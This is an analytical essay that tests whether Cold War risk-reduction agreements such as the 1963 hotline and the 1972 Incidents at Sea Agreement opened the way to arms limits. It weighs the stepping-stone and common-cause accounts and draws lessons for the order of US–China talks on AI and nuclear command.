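# Did the 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement lead to arms control? The US–Soviet record and the order of US–China AI talks

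## The agreements and what it means for one to lead to another

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, soon called the "hotline", for their leaders to use in an emergency. It was at first a teletype line. On 25 May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a set of rules for warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas. Neither agreement took a weapon out of service, but each came just before one that did restrict nuclear arms. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. On 26 May 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in two agreements that capped long-range missiles and missile defences. People have cited the hotline and the naval rules ever since as first steps that led to these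 limits. Whether they did is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "arms control" and "led to" mean.

On the day the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, the White House (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" and expressed hope for broader agreements.

The immediate reason for the hotline was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which followed the Soviet Union's placing of nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had to write to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive, as Steven Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. At the worst moment, Kennedy's advisers had two letters from Khrushchev that did not match. One offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and the other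 also asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The advisers had to guess which letter represented Moscow's position. When Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, Radio Moscow broadcast his answer. According to Miller, an attempt to raise the idea of a direct link in 1958 had come to nothing.

The question matters again because Washington and Beijing are deciding where to begin on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must not replace human judgment in the use of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US general Jack Shanahan takes this commitment as a sign of growing international consensus. This human-control statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the rest of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack, decides how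 to respond and sends the order. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, stresses the difference. In September 2026 the two governments added a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes their near-identical announcements side by side. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also reported a "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026).

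Commentators often cite the 1963 hotline when discussing AI. A proposal on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, uses it as precedent for an AI hotline, and Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* calls the proposed channel "a red telephone for the 21st century", although the 1963 hotline had no telephone. Others suggest that one agreement could lead to another. When the Biden administration floated a pact on notice of missile launches, a Deccan Herald report said this basic step could lead to other agreements among the nuclear powers, including restrictions on AI. This was the reporter's inference, and the article does not attribute it to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser whose remarks it covered. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) suggested that Trump "could begin with nuclear weapons" in his AI talks with Xi.

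### Risk reduction and arms control

A risk-reduction agreement covers communication, notice or conduct. It lowers the chance of unintended war without limiting the number or type of weapons. Arms control, in the narrow sense, is an agreed limit on the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. Diplomats use a third term, "confidence-building measure", for steps that make a rival's military activity easier to understand. Most risk-reduction agreements are of this kind. Ge Jun, a Chinese military officer and researcher, notes in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War* that Belgium and Italy proposed the term in 1973, at the preparatory talks for a European security conference. The term is already being applied to AI talks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that dialogue with China could serve as a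 confidence-building measure.

A hotline needs some equipment and a few operators but no inspectors, and either side can ignore it. A limit on missiles requires a government to give up something its armed forces want, in exchange for a promise it then has to check. The disputed claim is that easy agreements like the hotline help governments reach hard ones like missile limits.

The usual theory of confidence-building does not include the idea that it leads to arms control. Richard Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* describes the intended effect as a series of steps. Advance notice of a military exercise reduces secrecy, less secrecy leaves less room for miscalculation, and less miscalculation makes war less likely. Limits on weapons are not one of the steps. Darilek also stresses that the early European measures neither restricted nor reduced anybody's forces. The claim that they helped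 bring about arms control treaties is an additional one about politics, and it needs its own evidence.

Many writers nevertheless use "arms control" for all of these agreements. Miller calls the hotline the "first bilateral arms control agreement" between the two powers and the first exception to a long stalemate. This usage is reasonable, and the White House adopted it before he did, but it partly answers the question in advance. If the hotline was arms control, then arms control had already begun on 20 June 1963, and the hotline is both the proposed cause and part of the effect. Ge's usage creates a similar problem by broadening "confidence-building" instead. He usefully sorts the agreements into crisis management and arms control, but then calls both groups confidence-building measures. That makes SALT I a confidence-building measure, so it means very little to say that confidence-building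 led to SALT I. Darilek even places the test ban beside the hotline among the forerunners of confidence-building.

The narrow definition keeps cause and effect separate, but it makes some agreements hard to classify. The test ban counts as arms control because it restricted weapons testing, although both sides remained free to enlarge their arsenals and went on testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also counts, following the usual practice, although it restricts who may own nuclear weapons more than how many the owners may have. The Stockholm Document of 1986 is the hardest to classify. It constrained what armies could do by requiring states to give notice of their larger exercises up to two years ahead and to admit inspectors, but it did not limit the size of those armies, so it counts as risk reduction.

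### The agreements in order, 1958–1991

The main US–Soviet agreements, with the multilateral ones that both governments joined, run as follows.

| Date | Agreement or event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1958 | US, British and Soviet talks on a nuclear test ban open in Geneva | Arms control (talks only) |
| 10 November 1958 | Surprise Attack Conference opens in Geneva; no agreement | Risk reduction (talks only) |
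| 20 June 1963 | Hotline memorandum | Risk reduction |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Arms control |
| 27 January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty: no nuclear weapons in orbit | Arms control |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | Arms control |
| 11 February 1971 | Seabed Treaty: no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Arms control |
| 30 September 1971 | Agreement on accidents: immediate notice of an unexplained nuclear detonation | Risk reduction |
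| 30 September 1971 | Hotline upgrade: satellite circuits | Risk reduction |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Risk reduction |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Interim Agreement on offensive missiles | Arms control |
| 22 May 1973 | Protocol to the Incidents at Sea Agreement | Risk reduction |
| 22 June 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War: urgent consultation in a crisis | Risk reduction |
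| 3 July 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: no underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Arms control |
| 24 November 1974 | Vladivostok statement: outline of equal ceilings for a second SALT treaty | Arms control |
| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act: notice of large military manoeuvres in Europe | Risk reduction |
| 18 June 1979 | SALT II: ceilings on strategic weapons; never in force | Arms control |
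| 17 July 1984 | Hotline upgrade: facsimile | Risk reduction |
| 19 September 1986 | Stockholm Document: notice and inspection of exercises in Europe | Risk reduction |
| 15 September 1987 | Nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow | Risk reduction |
| 8 December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: elimination of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Arms control |
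| 31 May 1988 | Agreement on notice of ballistic missile launches | Risk reduction |
| 12 June 1989 | Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities | Risk reduction |
| 19 November 1990 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Arms control |
| 31 July 1991 | START I: reductions in strategic warheads and launchers | Arms control |

Small errors in dates can change the apparent order of events. The official treaty record, the U.S. State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, dates the naval agreement to 25 May 1972, a day before SALT I. Ge dates SALT I to 20 May, which would put the weapons limits five days before the naval rules and reverse any argument based on their order. Darilek places the Vladivostok meeting in 1975, but President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met there in November 1974, about eight months before the Helsinki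 Final Act.

### Three meanings of "led to"

In its weakest sense, "led to" means only "came before". The hotline meets that definition, since it was agreed 46 days before the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed. But it was the first agreement in the series, so it came before all the others too, including treaties that nobody would attribute to it. Signing dates also don't show when negotiations began. Test-ban talks opened in 1958, nearly five years before the hotline memorandum, and the SALT delegations had been meeting since November 1969 when the two navies agreed on their rules. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was signed one day before the SALT I agreements, too late for the signed text to affect the missile talks. If it had an influence, that came while the two negotiations were both under way.

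In a stronger sense, one agreement leads to another by making it easier to reach. Evidence for this would be something that passed from one negotiation to the next, such as people who had learned to work together, a procedure, a form of words or a working channel. The influence can also run the other way. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, a special group from the two SALT delegations produced the 1971 hotline upgrade, so in that case the arms control talks helped risk reduction. The risk reduction centres of 1987 are a mixed case. Darilek describes their main job as passing on the information and notices that other agreements required. This made treaties easier to run once governments had signed them, but it is not evidence that the centres made treaties easier to reach.

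"Lead to" can also mean *cause*, which is the meaning that matters to a government deciding what to put first on an agenda with Beijing. Testing for it means asking whether the two sides would have reached the limit on weapons if they had not signed the risk-reduction agreement and everything else had stayed the same. For 1963, this means removing only the hotline and keeping the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October, Kennedy and Khrushchev in office, and the long dispute over inspections. If the test ban would still have been signed on 5 August in the same form, the hotline did not cause it. If it would have been signed a year later or in a weaker form, the hotline deserves some of the credit. The hotline was indispensable only if the treaty would never have been signed without it.

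The result then depends largely on why the hotline is missing from this imagined 1963. If it were missing because Khrushchev had lost interest in dealing with Washington, the test ban would probably vanish too, but the exercise would have measured the effect of Soviet willingness to deal rather than the effect of the hotline. The obstacle has to be small and local, such as a dispute over the cable's route, so that the politics stay the same.

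The main alternative to a causal answer is a common cause, meaning that the same political conditions produced both kinds of agreement. Darilek's account of 1963 fits this explanation well, since he attributes both the hotline and the test ban to the climate that followed the Cuban crisis. Ge lists more conditions for the period as a whole: the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, the arms race was straining both economies, Washington wanted relief from Vietnam, and Moscow feared the thaw between the United States and China. He treats these as the background to all the agreements, including SALT I and the naval rules. If he is right, the two countries would probably have agreed to the missile limits in 1972 even without the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

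Advocates of the stepping-stone claim usually argue that a risk-reduction agreement makes later arms control more likely than it would otherwise have been, which is a little looser than strict causation. A single success or failure cannot settle whether they are right, so a test needs many cases and more than one pair of rivals. The most informative cases are agreements that governments signed while relations were bad, because a favourable political climate cannot explain them. The early 1980s offer a promising but imperfect test. Darilek singles out the initiative behind the 1984 hotline upgrade and the Stockholm negotiations as the two efforts that made headway while arms control was stuck, and the INF Treaty followed in December 1987. But Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, after the hotline upgrade and well before the treaty, so the change of leadership could also explain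 the treaty.

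## The argument that small agreements opened the way

On 10 June, ten days before the two governments signed the hotline memorandum, Kennedy (1963) argued in *American University Commencement* that governments could build peace through "concrete actions and effective agreements" that suited everyone involved, without waiting for human nature to change. He counted the proposed direct line to Moscow as one step towards better contact. He also announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for as long as other states also refrained. He said this declaration was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty", but he hoped it would help to bring one about, and that a treaty would help to bring about disarmament.

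Kennedy did believe in proceeding by steps, but the steps he named were a halt to tests, a test ban and then disarmament. He presented the hotline as a way to prevent delays and misreadings in a crisis. The White House connected the two ideas on 20 June, when it promised to "bend every effort to go on from this first step". Later accounts often credit the speech itself with opening the way to arms control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech*, it "helped usher in the era of nuclear arms control". According to the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy’s Momentous Two Days of Peace and Freedom in June, 1963*, it impressed Khrushchev and produced the first arms control treaty. The Wilson Center article also overstates Kennedy's concession by describing it as a promise to halt all nuclear testing, when the promise did not cover underground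 tests.

In 1961, two years before the hotline, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the theory in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated arms control as part of military strategy rather than its opposite. It argued that enemies with nuclear weapons still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in keeping any war small and in spending less on preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" for any military cooperation that serves those ends, whether it meant fewer weapons, different weapons or just better arrangements for handling the existing ones. By their reasoning, a hotline is worth having even if no treaty follows.

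The book supplies a premise for the stepping-stone claim, that rivals can cooperate on safety while they remain rivals, so they don't have to become friends before making a first agreement. Schelling also gave a reason to put communication first. In passages that Miller quotes, he argues that enemies who want to keep a war limited have to agree on the limits somehow, that this is hardest once fighting has begun, and that quick channels between heads of government may not exist unless somebody has thought to provide them. But he was writing about limits on fighting, which are a different matter from limits on arsenals.

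Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, set out the sequence most fully in the opening chapter of Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph's *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security* (1993). He describes three stages. The first, "conflict avoidance", covers hotlines, no-fly zones along a border and advance notice of exercises. Leaders can accept these measures easily because no sane government wants an accidental war. The second, "confidence-building", includes inviting a rival's officers to watch an exercise, which is much harder for leaders to accept while a serious dispute is still open. The last, strengthening the peace, comes after a settlement and includes almost unrestricted overflights and short-notice visits to barracks. The early measures serve as "tests of trust", and once peacemaking takes hold they have a "trampoline effect"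 that lets leaders move faster. Krepon places the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement among these early measures. In his account, they helped to prevent unintended escalation until Mikhail Gorbachev was ready to change course.

The trampoline comparison makes a modest claim, because a trampoline does nothing until somebody jumps. The hotline had been running for more than twenty years when Gorbachev took office. On this reading, the early agreements affected how fast the two sides moved after 1985, and perhaps whether they got that far without a war, but not whether their leaders wanted to settle. Krepon also makes a much stronger claim, that the early steps were "absolutely essential". His main evidence is that such steps came before the breakthroughs between Washington and Moscow, Egypt and Israel, and Argentina and Brazil. But by his own account, India and Pakistan had taken them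 too and were stuck. He adds that confidence-building measures made formal arms control easier to negotiate, but doesn't explain how. There are four plausible ways.

### Evidence that the rival keeps its word

A government that doubts whether its rival would honour a missile limit can start with an agreement whose violation would do it little harm. If the rival signs and complies, doubters at home have one less argument against a missile limit.

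How much this helps depends on how much compliance reveals. In his June speech Kennedy said that even the most hostile nations will keep treaty obligations, but "only those treaty obligations, which are in their own interest". If he was right, a government that keeps an easy agreement has shown only that the agreement was easy. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that its rival is reliable, meaning that it would keep a costly limit. A reliable rival would keep the small agreement 95 per cent of the time. An unreliable one, which loses almost nothing by complying, would keep it 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a rival who has complied is reliable is then

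0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Compliance raises the estimate by about one percentage point. If an unreliable rival would have kept the agreement only 30 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.76. Compliance with a small agreement therefore shifts the estimate much only if an unreliable rival would probably have broken it.

The Soviet record has examples for and against this argument. Moscow remained a party to the Incidents at Sea Agreement while it built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was signed the same week in 1972. Gorbachev's government later admitted the violation. Washington could learn very little about the radar from good Soviet conduct at sea. Accepting inspectors was more informative, because Moscow had resisted them for decades. Krepon notes that the Soviet Union first accepted mandatory on-site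 inspection in the Stockholm accord of 1986. Fifteen months later it signed the INF Treaty, which had far more intrusive inspections. However, Gorbachev was already in power when Moscow signed both.

### Osgood's scheme and the Kennedy experiment

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought that hostile governments would struggle to reach even a first agreement because each sees the other's offers as tricks. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that one of them act alone. It announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps. It names each step publicly in advance, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to reply with a step of its own choosing. The steps must be easy to check and must never weaken the government's ability to retaliate. If the rival responds,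 the next step can be slightly riskier. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists that move and then resumes its offers. Osgood called this "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT.

The scheme partly answers the problem that compliance can require little sacrifice. The government that moves first gives something up before it knows what it will get in return, and any reply is voluntary because the rival has signed nothing.

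Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who had published a similar strategy in 1962, thought that Kennedy had tried it. His article "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) treats the months after 10 June 1963 as a series of moves and replies. Kennedy announced a halt to atmospheric tests in a speech that day. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said that he was stopping production of strategic bombers. At the United Nations, each side dropped an objection to something the other wanted. The hotline memorandum, the test ban and a sale of American wheat followed. Etzioni conceded that most of the moves involved little sacrifice, since the United States had recently finished a large series of tests and the Soviet bombers were probably near the end of their production anyway. In his account, the exchange had slowed by late October. He considered it a partial test of the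 theory and found it encouraging.

There is some direct evidence that the speech made an impression. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev praised it warmly to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the test ban, though he was speaking to a guest with whom he had just reached a deal. The order of events fits Etzioni's account poorly, because at least two of the supposed replies were under way before the speech. According to Miller, Moscow had accepted the American proposal for a hotline on 5 April, about nine weeks earlier, and Kennedy announced in the speech itself that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold test-ban talks. That leaves the possibility that the speech sped up the test ban or helped it past some last obstacle.

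### Officials who know each other's terms

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had shaped President Carter's policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, offered a theory of how governments change their minds about such weapons. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) accepted that no general set of rules governed relations between the two powers, but he found rules with some force in parts of the relationship. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it revises the ends. He looked for learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. The amount of learning differed among these areas.

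Officials learn from agreements, but they also make agreements because of what they have already learned, and this two-way influence is the important point for the stepping-stone claim. The hotline, which concerned control of the weapons, followed a lesson learned in the Cuban crisis. Nye did endorse a stepping stone in a television interview preserved by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting as *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*. He thought the test ban was important in paving the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "but it was only a step", with plenty of hard bargaining still to do. He also called the test ban the first arms control agreement of any significance, which leaves the hotline out of the sequence.

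Argentina and Brazil give a clearer example of officials learning from each other. Both had secret nuclear programmes, and for years each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. David Albright's chronology in the handbook by Krepon and colleagues begins in 1980, when the two military governments agreed to exchange technicians and information on civilian nuclear work. In 1985 their elected successors set up a joint task force on nuclear policy, which became a permanent committee due to meet every 120 days. President José Sarney of Brazil took fifteen nuclear officials to Argentina's Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, which was not under international safeguards, in 1987, and President Raúl Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant at Ipero the next year. Specialists compared methods of accounting for nuclear material and worked on portable equipment to measure it. In 1991 the two countries agreed on a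 verifiable ban on making nuclear explosives. Inspectors verifying the ban would need the skills that the specialists had been practising together.

This supports the claim only if ignorance was one of the obstacles. Albright gives most of the credit to other causes. He calls the return of democracy the key development, because the new governments wanted growth and regarded the weapons programmes as an expensive distraction. Foreign suppliers also applied pressure. In September 1990 Germany, a major supplier to both countries, said that it would approve nuclear exports only to countries that put all their facilities under inspection. The motive for the ban was political, and the visits and the committee probably made it quicker to draft and easier to trust.

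### Machinery that serves the next agreement

In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to warn each other of accidents and of missile launches that might look like an attack. Miller notes that they chose the hotline to send these warnings. In 1987 they added a channel for routine notices, and this channel became the best example of one agreement using a system created under another.

On 15 September 1987 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The Americans put theirs in the State Department and the Soviets in the Ministry of Defence. Duty officers work around the clock and send written messages over satellite links, at first by fax. They do not negotiate or manage crises, and the leaders kept the hotline for emergencies. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had campaigned for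 such centres since the early 1980s and had hoped for more, including consultation on nuclear terrorism. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 as Secretary of the Navy.

A protocol to the agreement required the centres to send only the notices of ballistic missile launches that the two sides already owed each other under the 1971 agreement on accidents and the 1972 naval agreement. Either side could send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. At first, then, the centres gave the two sides a better way to meet obligations that were about fifteen years old.

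The centres soon carried more traffic. The INF Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, required the two countries to send its data and notices through them under Article XIII. Each side had to report where its missiles and launchers were and when it planned to destroy some of them, and had to give at least 16 hours' notice before a short-notice inspection. The centres began work on 1 April 1988, two months before the treaty took effect. An agreement of 31 May 1988 added at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. START I, signed in 1991, had a protocol on notifications that covered the movement, conversion and destruction of strategic weapons, as well as flight tests and inspections. These notifications also went through the centres.

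The centres did little to make the INF Treaty easier to reach. Negotiations on the missiles it covered had begun in 1981, and Reagan announced an agreement in principle on 18 September 1987, three days after the agreement on the centres was signed. Without the centres, the negotiators would have had to name another route for the treaty's notices, but they knew how to set up the bodies a treaty needed. SALT I had led to a standing commission on compliance, and the INF Treaty set up a similar one. The centres also drew on experience from arms control. Richard Perle and Robert Linhard, who led the American side in the talks that created them, had both worked on missile negotiations for years.

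START I is a better candidate, since its negotiators could watch the centres operate for three years before they signed. A government that has to rely on thousands of notices benefits from knowing that the system can carry them. But most of the notices the centres were carrying came from the INF Treaty, which was itself an arms control agreement.

Alternatively, measures like these may do more good inside a treaty than ahead of one. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, compiled data on 43 negotiations and agreements. She found that modest goals let governments agree quickly, but the resulting agreements did not last as long. Agreements with a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures, lasted longer. She measured durability, not whether one agreement leads to another, so her finding neither confirms nor refutes the stepping-stone claim. But it gives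 negotiators a reason to keep small measures on the agenda once the main talks begin.

### Political cover at home

A leader also has to win support for arms control from a legislature, an army and a public. A president who has signed a harmless agreement with an enemy, and suffered no damage from it, may find it easier to ask for more. Krepon gives an example from November 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He writes that they "changed nothing and everything". Both sides kept their targeting plans, but the experts who had made careers of planning nuclear war began to lose their standing. This declaration is the Cold War precedent closest in form to the 2024 statement on human control, since it concerned nuclear weapons but did not limit them. Krepon does not measure the experts' loss of standing, and the Senate's 93–5 vote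 for the INF Treaty in 1988 probably owed at least as much to Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist as to any such loss.

The public has to notice the success and connect it with the next proposal. Agreements against accidents are badly suited to this, because they succeed when nothing happens, and governments seldom publish hotline messages. The hotline memorandum and the naval rules took effect without a Senate vote. That made them easy to conclude, but it also meant no senator had gone on record for cooperation with Moscow by the time a treaty needed a two-thirds majority.

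Promoting a small agreement as the start of something larger can also backfire. Krepon reports a fear in South Asia that confidence-building would put leaders on a "slippery slope" to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People with this fear oppose the first step because they expect it to lead to others. Krepon replies, correctly, that leaders keep a veto at every stage, but this also means that the first step doesn't commit anyone to the second.

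### What the argument predicts

If a small agreement opened the way to a limit, the people who worked out the limit should have mentioned the agreement in their instructions and reports, borrowed its wording, sent messages through its channel or come from the team that negotiated it. A public mention is weak evidence because it is easy to make, but its absence is mildly informative. The preambles of the INF Treaty and START I both refer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not to the hotline or the naval rules. Stronger evidence would be a record of negotiators using something from the earlier agreement to resolve a point on which they were stuck.

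Rivals who have signed such agreements should also go on to accept limits more often than similar rivals who have not. Testing this requires a time limit, which Krepon's version does not supply. If early measures can have no effect for decades until the right leader arrives, no record without arms control could prove the theory wrong. The rivals compared must also want a settlement about equally, because that desire could produce both the early measures and the limits. The US–Soviet dates alone cannot rule this out, because both kinds of agreement cluster in 1971–1975 and 1986–1991, during two thaws in relations.

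## The argument that they did not

A thaw can produce both small agreements and arms control treaties without one helping the other. Leaders who want better relations sign what is ready, and the small agreements would come first because a memorandum on a teletype line takes less time to write than a treaty on missiles. Critics also object that the hotline and the naval rules were useful for reasons that had little to do with treaties, and that small agreements sometimes take the place of large ones.

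### A common cause

An invented example shows how a common cause can mislead. Of 100 periods in the history of hostile pairs of states, 50 are thaws and 50 are not. Governments sign a risk-reduction agreement in 40 of the thaws and in 10 of the other periods. A limit on weapons follows in half of the thaws and in a tenth of the other periods, whether or not the two sides signed a smaller agreement first. Limits therefore follow in 20 + 1 = 21 of the 50 periods with a small agreement, or 42 per cent, and in 5 + 4 = 9 of the 50 periods without one, or 18 per cent. Anyone who looked only at these totals would conclude that small agreements more than double the chance of arms control, although in this example they have no effect.

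The Cuban missile crisis is the obvious common cause of the 1963 hotline and test ban. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had no substantive results before the crisis, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within about nine months. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he worked on China and AI. He thinks the crisis gave leaders and negotiators on both sides a "visceral sense of responsibility" for preventing a catastrophe. Chinese leaders never went through anything similar, which he sees as one reason Beijing distrusts arms control.

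McGuire slightly overstates the earlier failure. The two governments informally paused nuclear testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union broke the pause in September 1961, and both joined the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent. But the contrast is still striking. The test-ban talks made no progress in the 21 months that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in office before the crisis, yet the two leaders had a treaty less than ten months after it.

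A shock in 1962 is a poor explanation for the agreements of 1972, and the conditions Ge lists explain them better. Of these, parity in nuclear arms probably mattered most for SALT I. A government that is far behind will not accept a freeze that keeps it there, and one that is far ahead has little reason to offer a freeze. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so both sides could accept one. Ge also lists Moscow's fear of the thaw between Washington and Beijing, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to settle soon.

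Ge also credits trade deals with making the Moscow summit of May 1972 possible. In November 1971, for example, a delegation led by the US Secretary of Commerce, Maurice Stans, signed contracts in the Soviet Union worth $136 million for grain and $125 million for mining and drilling equipment. At the summit, Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, and the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The summit gave both sets of negotiators the same deadline, which is enough to explain why they finished a day apart.

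The dates fit the Chinese part of this account less well. Nixon announced his visit to China on 15 July 1971, eight weeks after Washington and Moscow had settled the outline of SALT I. The opening to China may have brought the summit forward, but it probably did not produce the outline. Ge believes in gradual progress, but his example runs from the Non-Proliferation Treaty through SALT I to the INF Treaty, and each of these steps is itself a limit on weapons.

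*What History Can Teach* (2020), by the historian James Cameron, goes further and explains the treaties without the hotline or the naval rules. Cameron argues that American leaders used arms control to contain wider problems that might have led to war with Moscow. In the early 1960s the problem was Germany. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and then challenge the division of Europe, and Cameron follows other historians in treating Soviet pressure on Berlin as partly a warning about this. A ban on tests in the atmosphere made it much harder for a country without the bomb to develop one. Under an unwritten understanding that went with the ban, West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. The Cuban crisis still matters in this account, because it persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course.

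By 1969 the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, but Nixon faced opposition at home, where the war in Vietnam had turned many Americans against new weapons. In August the Senate approved funds for his missile defence system by a single vote. By late 1970 the missile talks had stalled, and Nixon had little to show for his policies on Vietnam or China. The White House then sped up the talks to get at least one visible success, which led to the outline of May 1971. Soviet leaders wanted to turn their new military strength into diplomatic standing. Cameron does not mention the hotline, though this proves little, because an essay on grand strategy would probably leave out a teletype line in any case. But his account gives both governments strong reasons to sign, and anyone who makes the stepping-stone claim has to show what the smaller agreements added to those reasons.

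John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) casts doubt on an assumption behind much of the claim, that governments fail to agree on limits because they don't trust each other. Maurer, whom Cameron quotes, distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different idea of what causes war. People who blame the arms industry and its allies want disarmament, those who blame weapons that favor whoever strikes first want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want an agreement that leaves those states weaker. He argues that governments usually pursue several of these at once, and that the Nixon administration did so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

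A government can seek arms limits for its own advantage without thinking well of its rival. Nixon wanted to cap a Soviet build-up that Congress might not have paid to match. According to Cameron, the Nixon administration also expected to keep its lead in warheads, with around 3,200 independently targeted ones after the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. American negotiators still had to know whether Moscow was complying, but SALT I relied on satellites and other national means of surveillance for this rather than trust.

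Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, made the most sweeping version of the argument. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (1989), written for the US Naval War College, he described an "arms control paradox" in which states cannot get arms control for the same reasons that they need it. If two sides can negotiate far-reaching limits, they have almost certainly stopped needing them. Gray argued that arms control depends heavily on relations between states, and he thought that the radical proposals of the late 1980s resulted from better relations and did not cause them. He pointed to the naval treaties between the world wars, which governments discarded as war approached. In *House of Cards* (1992), he extended the argument to the strategic arms talks that began in 1969. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) includes his aphorism that "arms control works best when least needed". David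 Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies a similar argument to the present, on the grounds that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it.

The paradox fits treaties better than it fits hotlines. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when they clearly needed it. If Gray is right, rivals can agree to reduce risks while they are hostile, but they cannot agree on serious arms limits until their relations change, however many hotlines they set up.

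Gray's rule is also hard to test, since its only measure of need is whether the two sides reached a deal. SALT I fits it poorly because relations were both hostile and improving when Nixon signed, 18 days after he announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2018) accepts that governments see less use in arms control as friction grows, but argues that keeping the risk of war low is also very valuable. Gray admitted that nobody can know which wars or accidents the process prevented.

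Even if thaws led to both the small agreements and the limits, the small agreements could still have contributed to the limits. In the invented example, suppose that limits had followed 24 of the 40 thaws with a small agreement instead of 20. The thaw would still be the main cause, but the small agreements would have raised the chance of a limit during a thaw from 50 to 60 per cent. The US–Soviet record contains at most three thaws, far too few to detect a difference of that size.

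Reaching an agreement even slightly sooner can matter, because thaws end. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The Senate had not voted on it when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Carter then asked senators to put it aside. If the treaty had been signed a year earlier, it would have had a better chance of ratification. There is no evidence that any earlier risk-reduction agreement sped up the signing, but such agreements could help in this way even if they and arms control treaties have a common cause.

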